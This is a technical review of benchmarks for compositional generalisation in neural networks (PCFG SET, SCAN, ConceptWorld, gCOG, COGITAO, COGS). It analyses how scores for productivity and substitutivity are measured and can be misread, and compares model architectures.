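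In PCFG SET's random test, instructions had 5.1 functions on average, and the transformer got 92 per cent of the instructions right, which works out to roughly 98.4 per cent per function. At that rate, it should get about 83 per cent right in the productivity test, where instructions averaged 11.5 functions, but it got 50 per cent. The same rough calculation gives 59 per cent for the LSTM and 69 per cent for the convolutional network, about twice what they achieved.

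Compounding errors therefore don't fully explain the result, but the calculation treats every function as equally hard. All three networks had difficulty with `repeat`, and a long instruction is more likely to contain it. A better control is to train a second network on the same number of examples, including some as long as those in the test. If both networks do equally badly on long instructions, the instructions are hard. If only the network trained without long examples does badly, it has failed to extrapolate.

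Hupkes and colleagues made this comparison with their networks from the random split. For any given number of functions, the transformer did worse when training had left out the long instructions. The LSTM and the convolutional network each did about as badly whether or not training had included them. Hupkes and colleagues conclude that all three struggle to generalise productively, but the comparison supports this only for the transformer.

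They also compared the networks at equal depth, and all three generally did worse when trained without long examples. That comparison is less fair because, at a depth of five, an instruction in the productivity test has at least nine functions, while one in the random test may have only five. A clean test of productivity would vary the depth while keeping the number of functions and the length of the output as constant as possible.

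### Stopping too early

A network may also fail on a long output for a reason unrelated to composition. It ends each output by producing a special end marker, and if no training output had more than 22 actions, it may have learned to produce the marker by about that point. It could then stop too soon on a command it could otherwise carry out correctly.

To check whether networks failed because they stopped too early, Lake and Baroni ignored the end marker and forced the networks to write answers of the correct length on the length split of SCAN. The accuracy of their best network for that test rose from 20.8 to 60.2 per cent, but that of the network that was best overall rose only from 13.8 to 23.6 per cent. Stopping too early was therefore a large part of the problem only for the first network. Even with this help, that network's accuracy fell from 96 per cent on commands that required 24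 actions to 23 per cent on those that required 48.

Training with the end marker can also do harm. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) compared networks trained with and without the marker, forcing all of them to produce answers of the correct length. Those trained without it did 40 per cent better on SCAN's length task. On a simpler task, closing brackets, networks trained without the marker handled sequences ten times longer than any in training. Networks trained with it tended to organise their internal states by position in the sequence, which helps little at positions beyond those seen in training.

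Csordás and colleagues traced the problem in transformers to the position encoding. The standard encoding marks each token's absolute position, so a network trained only on sequences of up to 22 tokens has had no training on the thirtieth position. A relative encoding represents only how far apart two tokens are. They combined it with a looped transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. When trained on outputs of up to 26 actions, this network got every command with a longer output right, while a standard transformer got about 30 per cent right.

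With the original limit of 22 actions, however, the improved network scored only 20 per cent. The same percentage of test commands use combinations that occur in training, which suggests that the remaining errors came from unfamiliar combinations. SCAN's length split therefore seems to have measured early stopping and missing combinations but hardly measured depth.

Early stopping played a smaller part in PCFG SET. Hupkes and colleagues counted how many of the wrong answers in the productivity test were fragments of the right answer, as they would be if the network had only stopped too soon. Such fragments made up 22 per cent of the LSTM's wrong answers, 6 per cent of the convolutional network's and 8 per cent of the transformer's. This count misses answers that stopped early and also contained another mistake, but it makes early stopping unlikely to be the main cause of the errors.

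### Better training raises the scores

Hupkes and colleagues warned that their scores should not count as general claims about the three kinds of network, because they had not tried to find the best settings. That was wise. Csordás and colleagues improved the transformer's results a great deal without adding any rules or special components for the task:

| Transformer on PCFG SET | More functions | New pairs |
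|---|---|---|
| Hupkes and colleagues | 50% | 72% |
| Much longer training | 65% | 87% |
| Same layer applied repeatedly | 78% | 93% |
| Relative positions as well | 85% | 96% |

In the longer training, the network went through the examples about 237 times instead of 25. They suggest that repeating one layer helps because an ordinary transformer may have to learn the same function separately in each layer where it might need it. With a single repeated layer, whatever the network learns about `reverse` is available at every step.

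These gains did not show up in ordinary tests, where all the transformers were already close to perfect. A researcher who stopped training when the score on familiar kinds of examples levelled off would have stopped too soon. But PCFG SET has no separate examples for choosing settings that generalise well, and Csordás and colleagues point out that developing a model on the test examples risks overfitting to them. The overlap in depth that affects the original 50 per cent also affects the 85 per cent.

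Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues (2021), in *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks*, provide evidence that productivity and substitutivity only partly share a cause, even though the two columns rise together. They trained small transformers on both PCFG SET and SCAN, and varied the position encoding, the number of layers and whether the network could copy tokens directly from its input. On PCFG SET, accuracy on inputs with more functions rose from 17 per cent in the basic design to 55 per cent in the best, and accuracy on new pairs rose from 43 to 77 per cent. On the "jump" test in SCAN, no version scored more than about 1 per cent.

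The changes that helped with longer instructions also helped networks recombine functions they had seen in many contexts, but did not help them use a word they had seen only on its own. Some of this contrast may be due to differences between the two languages. But the same changes raised accuracy on SCAN's length split from 0 to 18 per cent, so the lack of improvement on the "jump" test was not simply because nothing helped on SCAN.

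### Synonyms in PCFG SET

In their synonym test, Hupkes and colleagues gave `swap`, `repeat`, `append` and `remove_second` a second name each, such as `repeat_syn`, and calculated the consistency score. In the easier version, the second name replaced the first in a random half of that function's training examples. In the harder version, the second name appeared only in instructions with no other function, and these instructions made up 0.1 per cent of the training set.

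| | LSTM | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, both names equally common | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| Consistency, second name only in one-function instructions | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| In the harder version: both answers correct | 53% | 53% | 84% |
| In the harder version: same answer, among pairs with an error | 14% | 9% | 34% |

The transformer's 98 per cent looks far better than its 50 per cent in the productivity test, but consistent answers need not be correct. Suppose that a network's accuracy is a with the first name and b with the second. Its consistency C must then satisfy

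a + b − 1 ≤ C ≤ 1 − |a − b|.

The lower limit holds because two correct answers are always the same, and the upper limit holds because a correct answer always differs from a wrong one. A network that is 90 per cent accurate with each name must be at least 80 per cent consistent, even if it has not learned that the names are synonyms. A network that is always wrong can have any consistency from 0 to 100 per cent. The synonym test also used instructions of ordinary length, whereas the productivity test used only the longest. We therefore cannot conclude from the scores that synonyms are easier than depth.

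Consistency can be high because the network treats the names as interchangeable, or because it learned each of them separately and got both answers right. Wrong answers help distinguish these cases. A network that treated `repeat` and `repeat_syn` as the same word would make the same mistake with both, whereas two unrelated mistakes would rarely match because there are so many possible wrong answers.

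The bottom row of the table shows how often the two answers matched when at least one was wrong. Even for the transformer, the figure was only 34 per cent, so it did not treat the names as true synonyms. Most of its 90 per cent consistency came from pairs in which both answers were correct.

The embeddings are in line with these results. In the easier version, the transformer's embeddings for the two names were only 0.08 apart, compared with 0.78 between different functions. In the harder version, the distance between the two names grew to 0.37. However, closeness does not guarantee consistency. The LSTM's consistency fell from 80 to 60 per cent, even though its embeddings for the two names were about equally far apart in both versions.

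For substitutivity in the newer sense, the row for two correct answers is more informative than consistency. It shows that the transformer used the second name correctly in longer instructions at least 84 per cent of the time, although it had seen that name only in one-function instructions. This contrasts sharply with the result for "jump" in SCAN, which also appeared only on its own.

The likely reason is the same one that made "jump" harder than "turn left". A network has already learned from `repeat` how to double a string inside a longer instruction, so for `repeat_syn` it only needs to connect a new word to a familiar operation. In the "jump" test, both the word and the action are missing from every longer example. The type of network probably matters less, because the transformers of Ontañón and colleagues failed on "jump" as the older recurrent networks did.

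### A single score for both tests

Putting both tests on the same scale would make them easier to compare. Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, adapts the tests of Hupkes and colleagues for this purpose. The score uses the accuracy on a base set, acc(A), and the accuracy on a set that requires generalisation, acc(B). For yes-or-no questions, it is

score = (1 − 2 · max(0, acc(A) − acc(B))) · acc(A).

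In the productivity test, B contains longer texts than A. In the substitutivity test, which is still limited to synonyms, B contains texts with more words replaced. Both tests now measure a loss of accuracy, so the consistency score is no longer needed.

Duneau tested productivity and substitutivity on short stories about people moving between rooms, with questions such as "Is Bill in the kitchen?". The models combine a small component for each word according to the grammar of the story. Some use neural networks as components and others use simulated quantum circuits. Both kinds scored about 0.52 for productivity and 0.65 for substitutivity.

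These scores are easy to misread. A model that guesses at random gets half the answers right in both sets and so scores 0.5. A model with 95 per cent accuracy on A and 72 per cent on B scores only 0.51, although it has clearly learned more. Reporting the two accuracies as well is safer. They were 90 to 97 per cent on the training stories and 70 to 80 per cent on the test stories. Because A is the training set, ordinary overfitting also counts as a failure to generalise compositionally under this score.

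The two tests are not fully separate. Longer stories have more words to replace, so the stories with the most synonyms also tend to be longer, and Duneau suggests that the decline in the synonym test may partly reflect the models' trouble with length. A longer story also doesn't necessarily require deeper reasoning. For example, determining whether Bill is in the kitchen only requires finding the last sentence in which he moves.

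Duneau examined one of the quantum models to see why it did worse on longer stories. It had learned to answer something closer to "Is somebody in the kitchen?" than "Is Bill in the kitchen?". The model makes this mistake on short stories too, but its answer is often still right because few other people have gone to the kitchen. In a long story, someone else is more likely to have gone there, and the model then tends to answer yes.

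## Testing both senses with images: ConceptWorld and a later multimodal benchmark

With pictures, an experimenter can draw the same objects in a longer arrangement, or different objects in the same arrangement, and test one network on both. Klinger and colleagues, who gave substitutivity its newer sense, did this with five kinds of network, in two experiments on productivity and two on substitutivity. They concluded that the substitution tasks were "qualitatively harder". The raw scores seem to support this, but the tasks also differ in ways that have little to do with depth or substitution.

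### How ConceptWorld works

Klinger and colleagues call their system ConceptWorld. An experimenter defines a concept in logic, starting from the colours and positions of single points and building larger objects out of them. For example, the concept of an f-pentomino to the west of a z-pentomino (five points in the shape of a z) is

west(x, y) ∧ f-pent(y) ∧ z-pent(x),

where west(x, y) means that y lies to the west of x, and ∧ means "and". Each pentomino has its own definition in terms of five points. The program works down through the definitions until it reaches single points, chooses colours and positions that satisfy all of them, and draws a picture of 32 by 32 pixels.

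The networks had to sort such pictures into three to five classes:

- The multilayer perceptron (MLP) connects every pixel to every unit in the next layer, and treats neighbouring pixels no differently from distant ones.
- The convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters across the picture.
- ResNet is a deeper convolutional network. Klinger and colleagues shortened it, and in most experiments started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.
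- WReN adds a module that compares parts of the picture in pairs.
- PrediNet uses attention to pick out pairs of objects, and then computes relations between them.

All five networks had between 400,000 and 600,000 weights. Klinger and colleagues trained each one ten times from different random starting points and averaged the results. They report a separate F1 score for each class. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what a crude strategy would score on the same test, and that baseline varies between the experiments.

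### Longer rows of squares

ConceptWorld defines a sequence recursively, as either a single square or a square with another sequence directly to its east. In the simpler productivity experiment, the networks had to classify rows of small squares as all red, all blue or mixed. They were trained on rows of one or two squares and tested on rows of three, five or seven.

| F1 score | Mixed, 3 squares | Mixed, 5 | Mixed, 7 | All blue, 7 |
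|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, pretrained | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| ResNet, not pretrained | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| WReN | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| CNN | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| PrediNet | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| MLP | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

A network can get the fairly good scores reported for all-blue rows from colour alone. Suppose it labels every single-colour row correctly and splits the mixed rows evenly between red and blue. Two-thirds of the rows it labels blue are then all blue, so its precision is 0.67. It misses no all-blue rows, so its recall is 1 and its F1 for that class is 0.8. The MLP scored exactly this on rows of five and seven squares, and Klinger and colleagues suggest that it had learned to average the pixel values. By length seven the CNN was doing almost the same.

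Only the mixed rows are informative, and even they hardly test depth. A longer row has a more deeply nested definition, but a network can classify it just by finding some red and some blue, which takes no more steps for seven squares than for two. As in SCAN's length split, the test inputs are longer but do not require a deeper computation.

The networks may have failed because the training rows were too uniform. Every mixed row in training had two squares, one red and one blue. The test rows all had an odd number of squares, so none had equal amounts of the two colours, and in a row of seven one colour might fill only a single square. A network that had learned "half red, half blue" would do worse as the rows got longer. Testing rows of four and six squares, with equal and unequal mixtures, would have separated the effect of length from that of proportion.

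### Chains of keys and locks

The other productivity experiment is based on Box-World, a game in which an agent collects keys and opens boxes until it reaches a gem. Klinger and colleagues turned it into an image classification task. A key opens a lock of the same colour, and each lock sits beside the object it locks, which is either another key or the gem. A picture is a "solution" if the chain leads to the gem and a "distractor" if it ends at a key that opens nothing. A third class consists of single squares. The networks trained on chains of length one and two.

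This comes closer to a real test of productivity, since a longer chain has more keys to match with locks.

| F1 score | Solution, length 3 | Distractor, length 3 | Solution, length 5 | Distractor, length 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, pretrained | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| WReN | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| CNN | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| PrediNet | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| MLP | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

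Guessing at random between solution and distractor would give an F1 score of 0.5 on each. WReN scored higher than this on solutions only because it called most chains solutions. A network that called every chain a solution would score 0.67 on solutions and zero on distractors. Klinger and colleagues describe the F1 scores at length three as around 0.6. This makes sense only as an average that includes the single squares, which most of the networks recognised almost perfectly.

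So no network could distinguish complete longer chains from incomplete ones. But the published tables give no scores for chains of the training lengths, so it isn't clear how well the networks had learned the task. If they could not classify new chains of length two, their failure at length three would not show a lack of productivity.

Networks had done far better in the original game. In *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018) trained agents on levels that required opening one to four boxes. An agent with attention then solved more than 88 per cent of levels that required six, eight or ten. An agent with convolutional layers in place of attention solved 5 per cent of the levels that required six and none of those that required more.

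One likely reason for the difference from ConceptWorld is that the agent moves one step at a time and sees a new picture after each move. Each box it opens shortens the remaining chain, until it is no longer than the chains in training. The agent without attention had the same advantage and still failed, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

### Patterned squares

In their simpler substitution experiment, Klinger and colleagues trained the networks on squares of four points in four patterns: all red, all blue, striped and checkerboard. They then replaced each point with a small square of the same colour.

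```
training       test

R B            R R B B
B R            R R B B
               B B R R
               B B R R
```

The correct label stays the same, so the enlarged checkerboard still counts as a checkerboard.

| F1 score | All blue | All red | Stripes | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, pretrained | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| WReN | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| CNN | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
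| PrediNet | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| MLP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Klinger and colleagues write that no network generalised to the larger stripes and checkerboards. The CNN scored 0.66 on stripes, but mostly because it favoured that label. If it confused the two patterns only with each other, then judging by its scores, it chose correctly about 56 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. The MLP did no better. It separated the plain squares from the patterned ones perfectly, which it could do by colour, but in effect guessed between the two patterns.

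The test doubles the size of the pattern as well as adding a level of nesting. Jansson and Lindeberg (2021), in *Scale-invariant scale-channel networks*, explain that a standard convolutional network has a preferred scale, set by the fixed size of its filters, and is less accurate on sizes missing from its training data. They built networks that process a picture at several scales at once. After training on handwritten digits of a single size, the networks recognised digits almost equally well over an eightfold range of sizes.

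A network of that kind might pass the checkerboard test because the test picture is an enlarged copy of the training picture, without representing the large square as four smaller ones. Both success and failure on this test are therefore weak evidence about composition.

### Replacing members of a sequence

The last experiment keeps the structure fixed. Type 1 consists of red squares and f-pentominoes, and type 2 consists of blue squares and z-pentominoes. The networks trained on single objects of both types and on pairs of squares. They were then tested on pairs in which pentominoes replaced one or both squares.

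Klinger and colleagues also tried a curriculum in which the networks learned the two types before the pairs. The table gives the average F1 over the three classes of pair (type 1, type 2 and mixed), with and without the curriculum. Guessing evenly among all five classes would score 0.20.

| Average F1 on pairs | One replaced | Two replaced | One replaced, curriculum | Two replaced, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
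| ResNet, pretrained | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| WReN | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| CNN | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| PrediNet | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| MLP | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

After one replacement, the CNN scored between 0.06 and 0.12 on the three classes, and after two it scored zero on all of them. Scores this far below chance suggest a consistent mistake. Klinger and colleagues found that ResNet labelled pairs as if they were single objects, and the CNN's other scores fit the same explanation. A network that labelled all single objects correctly, but also labelled half the pairs as a single object of type 1 and half as a single object of type 2, would score 0.57 on each type, and the CNN scored 0.56 and 0.58 with both squares replaced.

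This mistake is understandable. Pentominoes appeared in training only on their own, so the rule "if there is an f-pentomino, answer type 1" always gave the right answer during training. Nothing in a picture shows that an f-pentomino belongs with a red square. A square's type depends on its colour, while a pentomino's type depends only on its shape. The only link between the f-pentomino and the red square is their shared label, which a network can learn separately for each.

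Klinger and colleagues report that the curriculum helped ResNet slightly and made every other network worse. This is true of the scores on single objects, but WReN and PrediNet improved on pairs with both squares replaced. Every network still scored below chance on those pairs. Klinger and colleagues suggest that learning the types first does little to help a network that has no mechanism for composing them.

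### Whether substitution is harder

The four experiments don't show whether productivity or substitution is harder to learn. The conclusion that substitution is harder rests on comparing ResNet's 0.99 on mixed rows of three squares with its near-zero scores on pairs of pentominoes. But the rows required only a check for two colours, while the pentominoes required the networks to infer an arbitrary category and then use it in a new place. The chains of keys and locks are a fairer example of productivity, and every network scored at or below chance on them.

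Networks can do much better at substitution when the new object's role is visible in the picture. In *An Explicitly Relational Neural Network Architecture*, Shanahan, Nikiforou and colleagues (2019) introduced PrediNet and trained it on pictures of pentominoes to judge relations such as whether two objects are the same. They tested it on shapes made of six squares and on striped squares, both in new colours. PrediNet was right 95 to 100 per cent of the time on every relation tested. A simple MLP scored 96 per cent on "same" with the six-square shapes, but only 82 per cent on the hardest relation. These relations hold between objects of any kind, so the networks did not have to learn which shapes belong together.

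Shanahan and colleagues also used a larger PrediNet, with 32 attention heads, each of which selects its own pair of objects, and 16 relations, whereas the version in ConceptWorld had two of each. The smaller version's poor results are therefore weak evidence against the design, although Shanahan and colleagues got similar results when they varied the numbers of heads and relations.

Zambaldi and colleagues also tested substitution in Box-World, using combinations of key and lock that had appeared in training only on false trails, never on the way to the gem. The agent with attention solved 97 per cent of these levels, compared with 13 per cent for the agent without it. In this game, the agent with attention therefore passed both tests, while the other failed both.

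*KamonBench* (Sproat and Peluchetti, 2026) offers a cleaner substitution test with pictures of Japanese family crests, in which a motif such as a crab sits inside a container such as a circle. Some pairs of container and motif appear only in the test, but each container and motif in them also appears in training as part of other pairs. Real crests can have containers inside containers, but the released pictures never have more than one container, so the benchmark doesn't test productivity.

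### Questions about a grid of letters

*On the Generalization Capacity of Neural Networks During Generic Multimodal Reasoning* (Ito, Dan and colleagues, 2024) tests both abilities within one task. Its benchmark, gCOG, pairs an instruction with a ten-by-ten grid of coloured letters. A simple instruction applies one operator to an object, as in "Does an orange t exist?" or "Get the location of the blue z". Eight operators, 26 letters and 10 colours give 2,080 simple instructions. Longer instructions join simple ones with "if", "then" and "else", and can nest to any depth.

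The benchmark can produce images, but Ito and colleagues gave the networks a token for each square of the grid instead. This removes the need to interpret an image, so errors are more likely to come from reasoning. They compared two recurrent networks with four transformer-based designs, all trained from scratch on tens of millions of examples. The designs differ mainly in how they combine the instruction and the grid. Two use cross-attention, in which queries from one source select information from another. In the simpler version, the queries come from the instruction, and the keys and values come from the grid. The other version, modelled on the Perceiver, has a separate set of vectors that draws information first from the instruction and then from the grid.

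Ito and colleagues tested three kinds of generalisation.

The networks were trained on grids with one to five distractors (irrelevant objects) and tested on grids with up to 40. The two designs with cross-attention did very well, but most of the others got much worse as the number of distractors rose from 10 to 20. This test measures neither productivity nor substitutivity, because the instruction and its structure stay the same.

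**Systematicity.** The easier version paired a familiar object with an operator it had not appeared with in training. For example, a network trained on "Does a blue a exist?" and "Get the location of the red b" might have to answer "Does a red b exist?". This also tests substitutivity, with a filler the network already knows from other structures. Chance was 33 per cent. Every design got more than 78 per cent right, and both with cross-attention got more than 97 per cent.

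The harder version used new combinations of operators in instructions with one "if". The Perceiver design did best, scoring 65.7 per cent. It scored only 75.4 per cent on new examples of combinations it had trained on, although all the networks had reached at least 98 per cent on the training examples. Most of its errors on the new combinations therefore reflect ordinary overfitting, and only about ten percentage points are due to the combinations being new.

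For the productivity test, the networks were trained on instructions with at most one "if" and tested on instructions with further conditionals nested inside. None did better than chance. Relative position encodings, which had helped with longer inputs in SCAN and PCFG SET, made no difference here.

Ito and colleagues also varied the size of a standard transformer from one to four layers and from one to eight attention heads. More layers clearly improved its handling of distractors and new combinations, and more heads helped a little. Neither had any effect on productivity. The largest model was small, so the result doesn't rule out an effect at much greater scale.

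Substitution was the easier task here, which reverses the order that Klinger and colleagues proposed. Ito and colleagues suggest that exchanging tokens within a known structure takes less abstraction than building a new structure, and they know of no mechanism in transformers for the latter. The training examples may also have contributed. They paired "red b" with several operators before the test paired it with a new one, but they never placed one conditional inside another. A fairer comparison would include some nested conditionals in training and test on more deeply nested ones.

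Results on mazes suggest that networks can sometimes solve larger problems than those they were trained on if they can repeat a computation. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), recurrent networks trained on small mazes did better on large ones than networks with a fixed series of layers, and solved more than 70 per cent of the large mazes when allowed five more repetitions than in training. But such networks may be learning a method that works only for one kind of maze. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) reports that they failed on mazes containing loops, which were absent from their training mazes, and that adding loops to a tiny fraction of those mazes greatly improved the results.

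### Replacing an object or an operation

A more recent benchmark, *COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2025), shows that substitution is harder for some roles than for others. Networks had to apply transformations such as "move up" and "rotate" to the objects in a grid, and an answer counted as correct only if the whole output grid was right. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the four transformer designs tested.

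| What changes in the test | Familiar kind of example | Changed example |
|---|---|---|
| New pair of transformations | 17–81% | 0–0.1% |
| Three transformations instead of one or two | 29–84% | 4–8% |
| Multicoloured, asymmetric objects instead of plain, symmetric ones | 46–87% | 19–38% |
| Three or four objects instead of one or two | 94–100% | 79–90% |

New pairs of transformations and new kinds of object both count as substitutions, but the networks did far better with new kinds of object than with new pairs. New pairs were even harder than an extra step. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues found that the networks often applied a transformation familiar from training instead of the one in the instruction.

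Some errors on new objects may come from ambiguous training data rather than a failure of substitution. Different transformations can have the same result on a symmetric object, just as `reverse` and `swap` do on a string of two letters. A network trained only on symmetric objects may therefore lack the evidence to tell which transformation to learn.

One of the four designs applies the same layers repeatedly, as the successful maze networks do. It was the only one to solve any examples with new pairs, but it solved just 0.1 per cent of them. It solved 7 per cent of the three-step examples, about the same as two of the designs without repetition. Being able to repeat a computation is evidently not enough if the network has not learned the individual steps in a form it can reuse.

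## Testing both senses with sentence meanings: COGS and SLOG

English sentences have many more roles to fill than commands and grids do. Two benchmarks, COGS and its extension SLOG, use English sentences to test familiar words in new roles separately from new structures. On COGS, ordinary networks soon learned to handle familiar words in new roles but kept failing on sentences nested more deeply than those in training. They also failed on a test that involves neither deeper nesting nor a word in a new role.

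### The COGS task

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, generated English sentences from a small grammar and paired each with a logical form, a formula that states who did what to whom. A network reads the sentence and has to write the formula. For "The baby liked the hedgehog", the formula is

```
*baby(x_1) ; *hedgehog(x_4) ; like.agent(x_2, x_1) AND like.theme(x_2, x_4)
```

The number in each variable is the position of a word in the sentence, counting from zero. An asterisk marks a noun that follows "the". The agent is whoever performs the action, and the theme is whatever undergoes it. Scores are exact-match accuracy.

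The training set has 24,155 examples. The test covers 21 cases with 1,000 sentences each, of which 18 test lexical generalisation and three test structural generalisation:

| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | A hedgehog ate the cake. | The baby liked the hedgehog. |
| Structural, greater depth | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table. | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor. |
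| Structural, moved modifier | Noah ate the cake on the plate. | The cake on the table burned. |

The lexical example tests substitutivity in the newer sense, because "hedgehog" appears only once in training, as a subject, and then appears as an object in the test.

Two cases test depth, one by adding prepositional phrases, as in the table, and the other by nesting clauses, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced". Training sentences have at most two levels of nesting, while test sentences have three to twelve. In the example about Ava's ball, the extra level adds `*floor(x_12)` and `table.nmod.on(x_9, x_12)` to the formula, where `nmod.on` means that the first noun has a modifier beginning with "on".

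In the moved-modifier case, prepositional phrases modify only objects in training and only subjects in the test. The formula for the example must make the cake the theme of "burned", even though "table" comes right before the verb.

### The original scores

Kim and Linzen trained a small transformer and two kinds of LSTM on this task alone. All three got at least 96 per cent right on new sentences of familiar kinds. On the 21 generalisation cases, the transformer averaged 35 per cent, an LSTM that reads from left to right 32 per cent, and one that reads in both directions 16 per cent. The table gives the range of scores within each group of cases.

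| What is new in the test | Cases | Transformer | Left-to-right LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A noun in a new role ("hedgehog" as object) | 4 | 30–87% | 4–51% |
| A word that training shows only on its own ("A shark examined the child") | 5 | 0–17% | 0–17% |
| A verb in a new construction ("blessed" becomes "was blessed") | 6 | 38–99% | 26–79% |
| A noun with a new kind of verb ("The cobra froze") | 3 | 45–69% | 56–87% |
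| A modifier on the subject | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| More deeply nested clauses | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| More deeply nested prepositional phrases | 1 | 0% | 2% |

The hardest lexical cases involved words that appeared in training only on their own, much like "jump" in SCAN. When Kim and Linzen provided 100 training examples for each key word instead of one, the transformer's average score on the lexical cases rose from 41 to about 73 per cent, but its scores on the structural cases stayed at zero.

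The few successes on greater depth all came at depth three, the smallest new depth, and their outputs were no longer than 120 tokens, well within the training maximum of 153. About 90 per cent of the errors on the depth cases were outputs that ended too soon, so the difficulty may be length rather than depth, as in SCAN.

Length could explain much of the transformer's failure on deeper sentences, because the transformer got only 13 per cent right on sentences of familiar depth whose formulas exceeded 95 tokens. The LSTMs got 68 per cent right on those long formulas but almost none of the deeper sentences, so length alone is unlikely to explain their failure.

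### What the overall score hides

Since each case has the same number of test sentences, the overall accuracy is

overall = (18L + 3S) / 21,

where L is the average on the lexical cases and S the average on the structural ones. A model that is perfect on the lexical cases and always wrong on the structural ones scores 18/21, or 85.7 per cent.

T5, a language model that Google trained on a large amount of text and released in 2019, scores 83 per cent after training on COGS. Nearly all of the improvement over the earlier score of 35 per cent was in substitution. T5 gets 97 per cent on the lexical cases, but 9 per cent on deeper prepositional phrases and zero on both deeper clauses and moved modifiers.

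### Whether substitution is only template filling

*Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (Yao and Koller, 2022) describes lexical generalisation as "smart template filling". The formula for "The baby liked the hedgehog" has the same shape as formulas in the training set, so a network can reuse that shape and insert other words without knowing how sentences are built. In a structural case, no training formula has the right shape, so the network must assemble one. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues, 2022) argues that structural generalisation needs a parser, a system that works out which words group together and then combines their meanings accordingly.

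The distinction matches the two machines described earlier, since the template machine would pass the lexical cases and fail at new depths. The evidence comes from comparing general-purpose networks, which write out the formula one token at a time, with systems that have composition built in and build a tree first. BART, another language model of T5's generation, belongs to the first group, and LeAR and the AM parser belong to the second.

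| | Lexical | Moved modifier | Deeper clauses | Deeper prepositional phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 91% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| T5 | 97% | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| LeAR | 99% | 93% | 100% | 99% |
| AM parser | 100% | 78% | 100% | 99% |

The AM parser uses a neural network to choose a small piece of meaning for each word and to decide which words depend on which. Fixed rules then join the pieces, and they work the same way however deeply the sentence is nested. One rule fills an empty slot, such as the agent of a verb, and another attaches a modifier.

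But the rules alone were not enough. Without information about the distance between words, the AM parser scored only 41 per cent on more deeply nested prepositional phrases, because it could not determine which noun each phrase modified. In COGS a prepositional phrase always modifies the noun just before it, and adding distances let the parser learn this.

Weißenhorn and colleagues also found that "template filling" can be harder than it sounds. When the AM parser had only one training example for each key word, it averaged 90 per cent on the structural cases but 76 per cent on the lexical ones, the reverse of T5's pattern. It typically built the right formula but put in the wrong word, such as "Emma" for "Charlie".

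### Changing the output

The general-purpose networks may interpret the sentences correctly and make errors only in writing the formulas. Yao and Koller tested this with questions in plain English. A network is given a deeply nested sentence about Ava and the question "What did Ava see?", and has to copy out the right words. T5 got 97 per cent right on deeper prepositional phrases, 95 per cent on deeper clauses and 100 per cent on moved modifiers.

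However, a network can often answer these questions by copying everything after the verb, so Yao and Koller wrote harder ones. In "Noah ate the cakes beside a plate that was cooked", only the singular "was" shows that the plate was cooked, not the cakes. T5 got 22 per cent right when the test used a new combination of singular and plural. The formulas therefore account for only part of the difficulty.

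Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, objected to the format of the formulas. COGS splits a variable like `x_3` into three tokens, but only the number carries information. Removing the `x` and the underscore left the meaning of the formulas unchanged, yet it raised a transformer's accuracy from 62 to 81 per cent on names like "Paula", which appear alone in training and as objects in the test.

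That change did little for the structural cases, but joining training examples into longer ones and rewriting the formulas in equivalent ways helped. Wu and colleagues point out that a deeper sentence can require variable numbers that never occurred in training, although the choice of numbers does not affect the meaning. Kim and Linzen had found that only 0.5 per cent of the errors on the depth cases had the right structure and the wrong numbers. But that count would miss other kinds of error that a network made after reaching an unfamiliar number.

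ReCOGS, the revised benchmark, ignores differences in numbering and order when scoring. Bruns (2025), in *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing*, tested a small transformer on a version of it. The network scored 52 per cent on deeper clauses, 40 per cent on deeper prepositional phrases and 20 per cent on moved modifiers. Its overall score of 89 per cent implies about 97 per cent on the lexical cases. The format therefore contributed a lot to the zeros in the original results, but the gap between lexical and structural cases is still large.

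Simplifying the formulas too much can also change their meaning. Wu and colleagues show that a popular version of COGS without variables translates "A zebra needs to walk" into a formula that means "A zebra needs a zebra to walk", which could be about two different zebras. They conclude that the high scores on this version are partly illusory.

### Whether a network needs trees

Yao and Koller also replaced the formulas with parts of speech, so that a network only had to label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. T5 still scored 4 per cent or less on each structural case. A lookup table that gives every word its most common label scored between 92 and 100 per cent.

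Yao and Koller count this table among their "structure-aware" models because it always produces exactly one label per word. That stretches the term, since the table contains no information about how words group together. Its success suggests that some of T5's failures come from having to generate an output of the right length and order, which has little to do with trees. Petit, Corro and Yvon (2023) subtitled their paper on COGS "Supertagging Is (Almost) All You Need". A supertagger gives each word a detailed label that records what the word can combine with.

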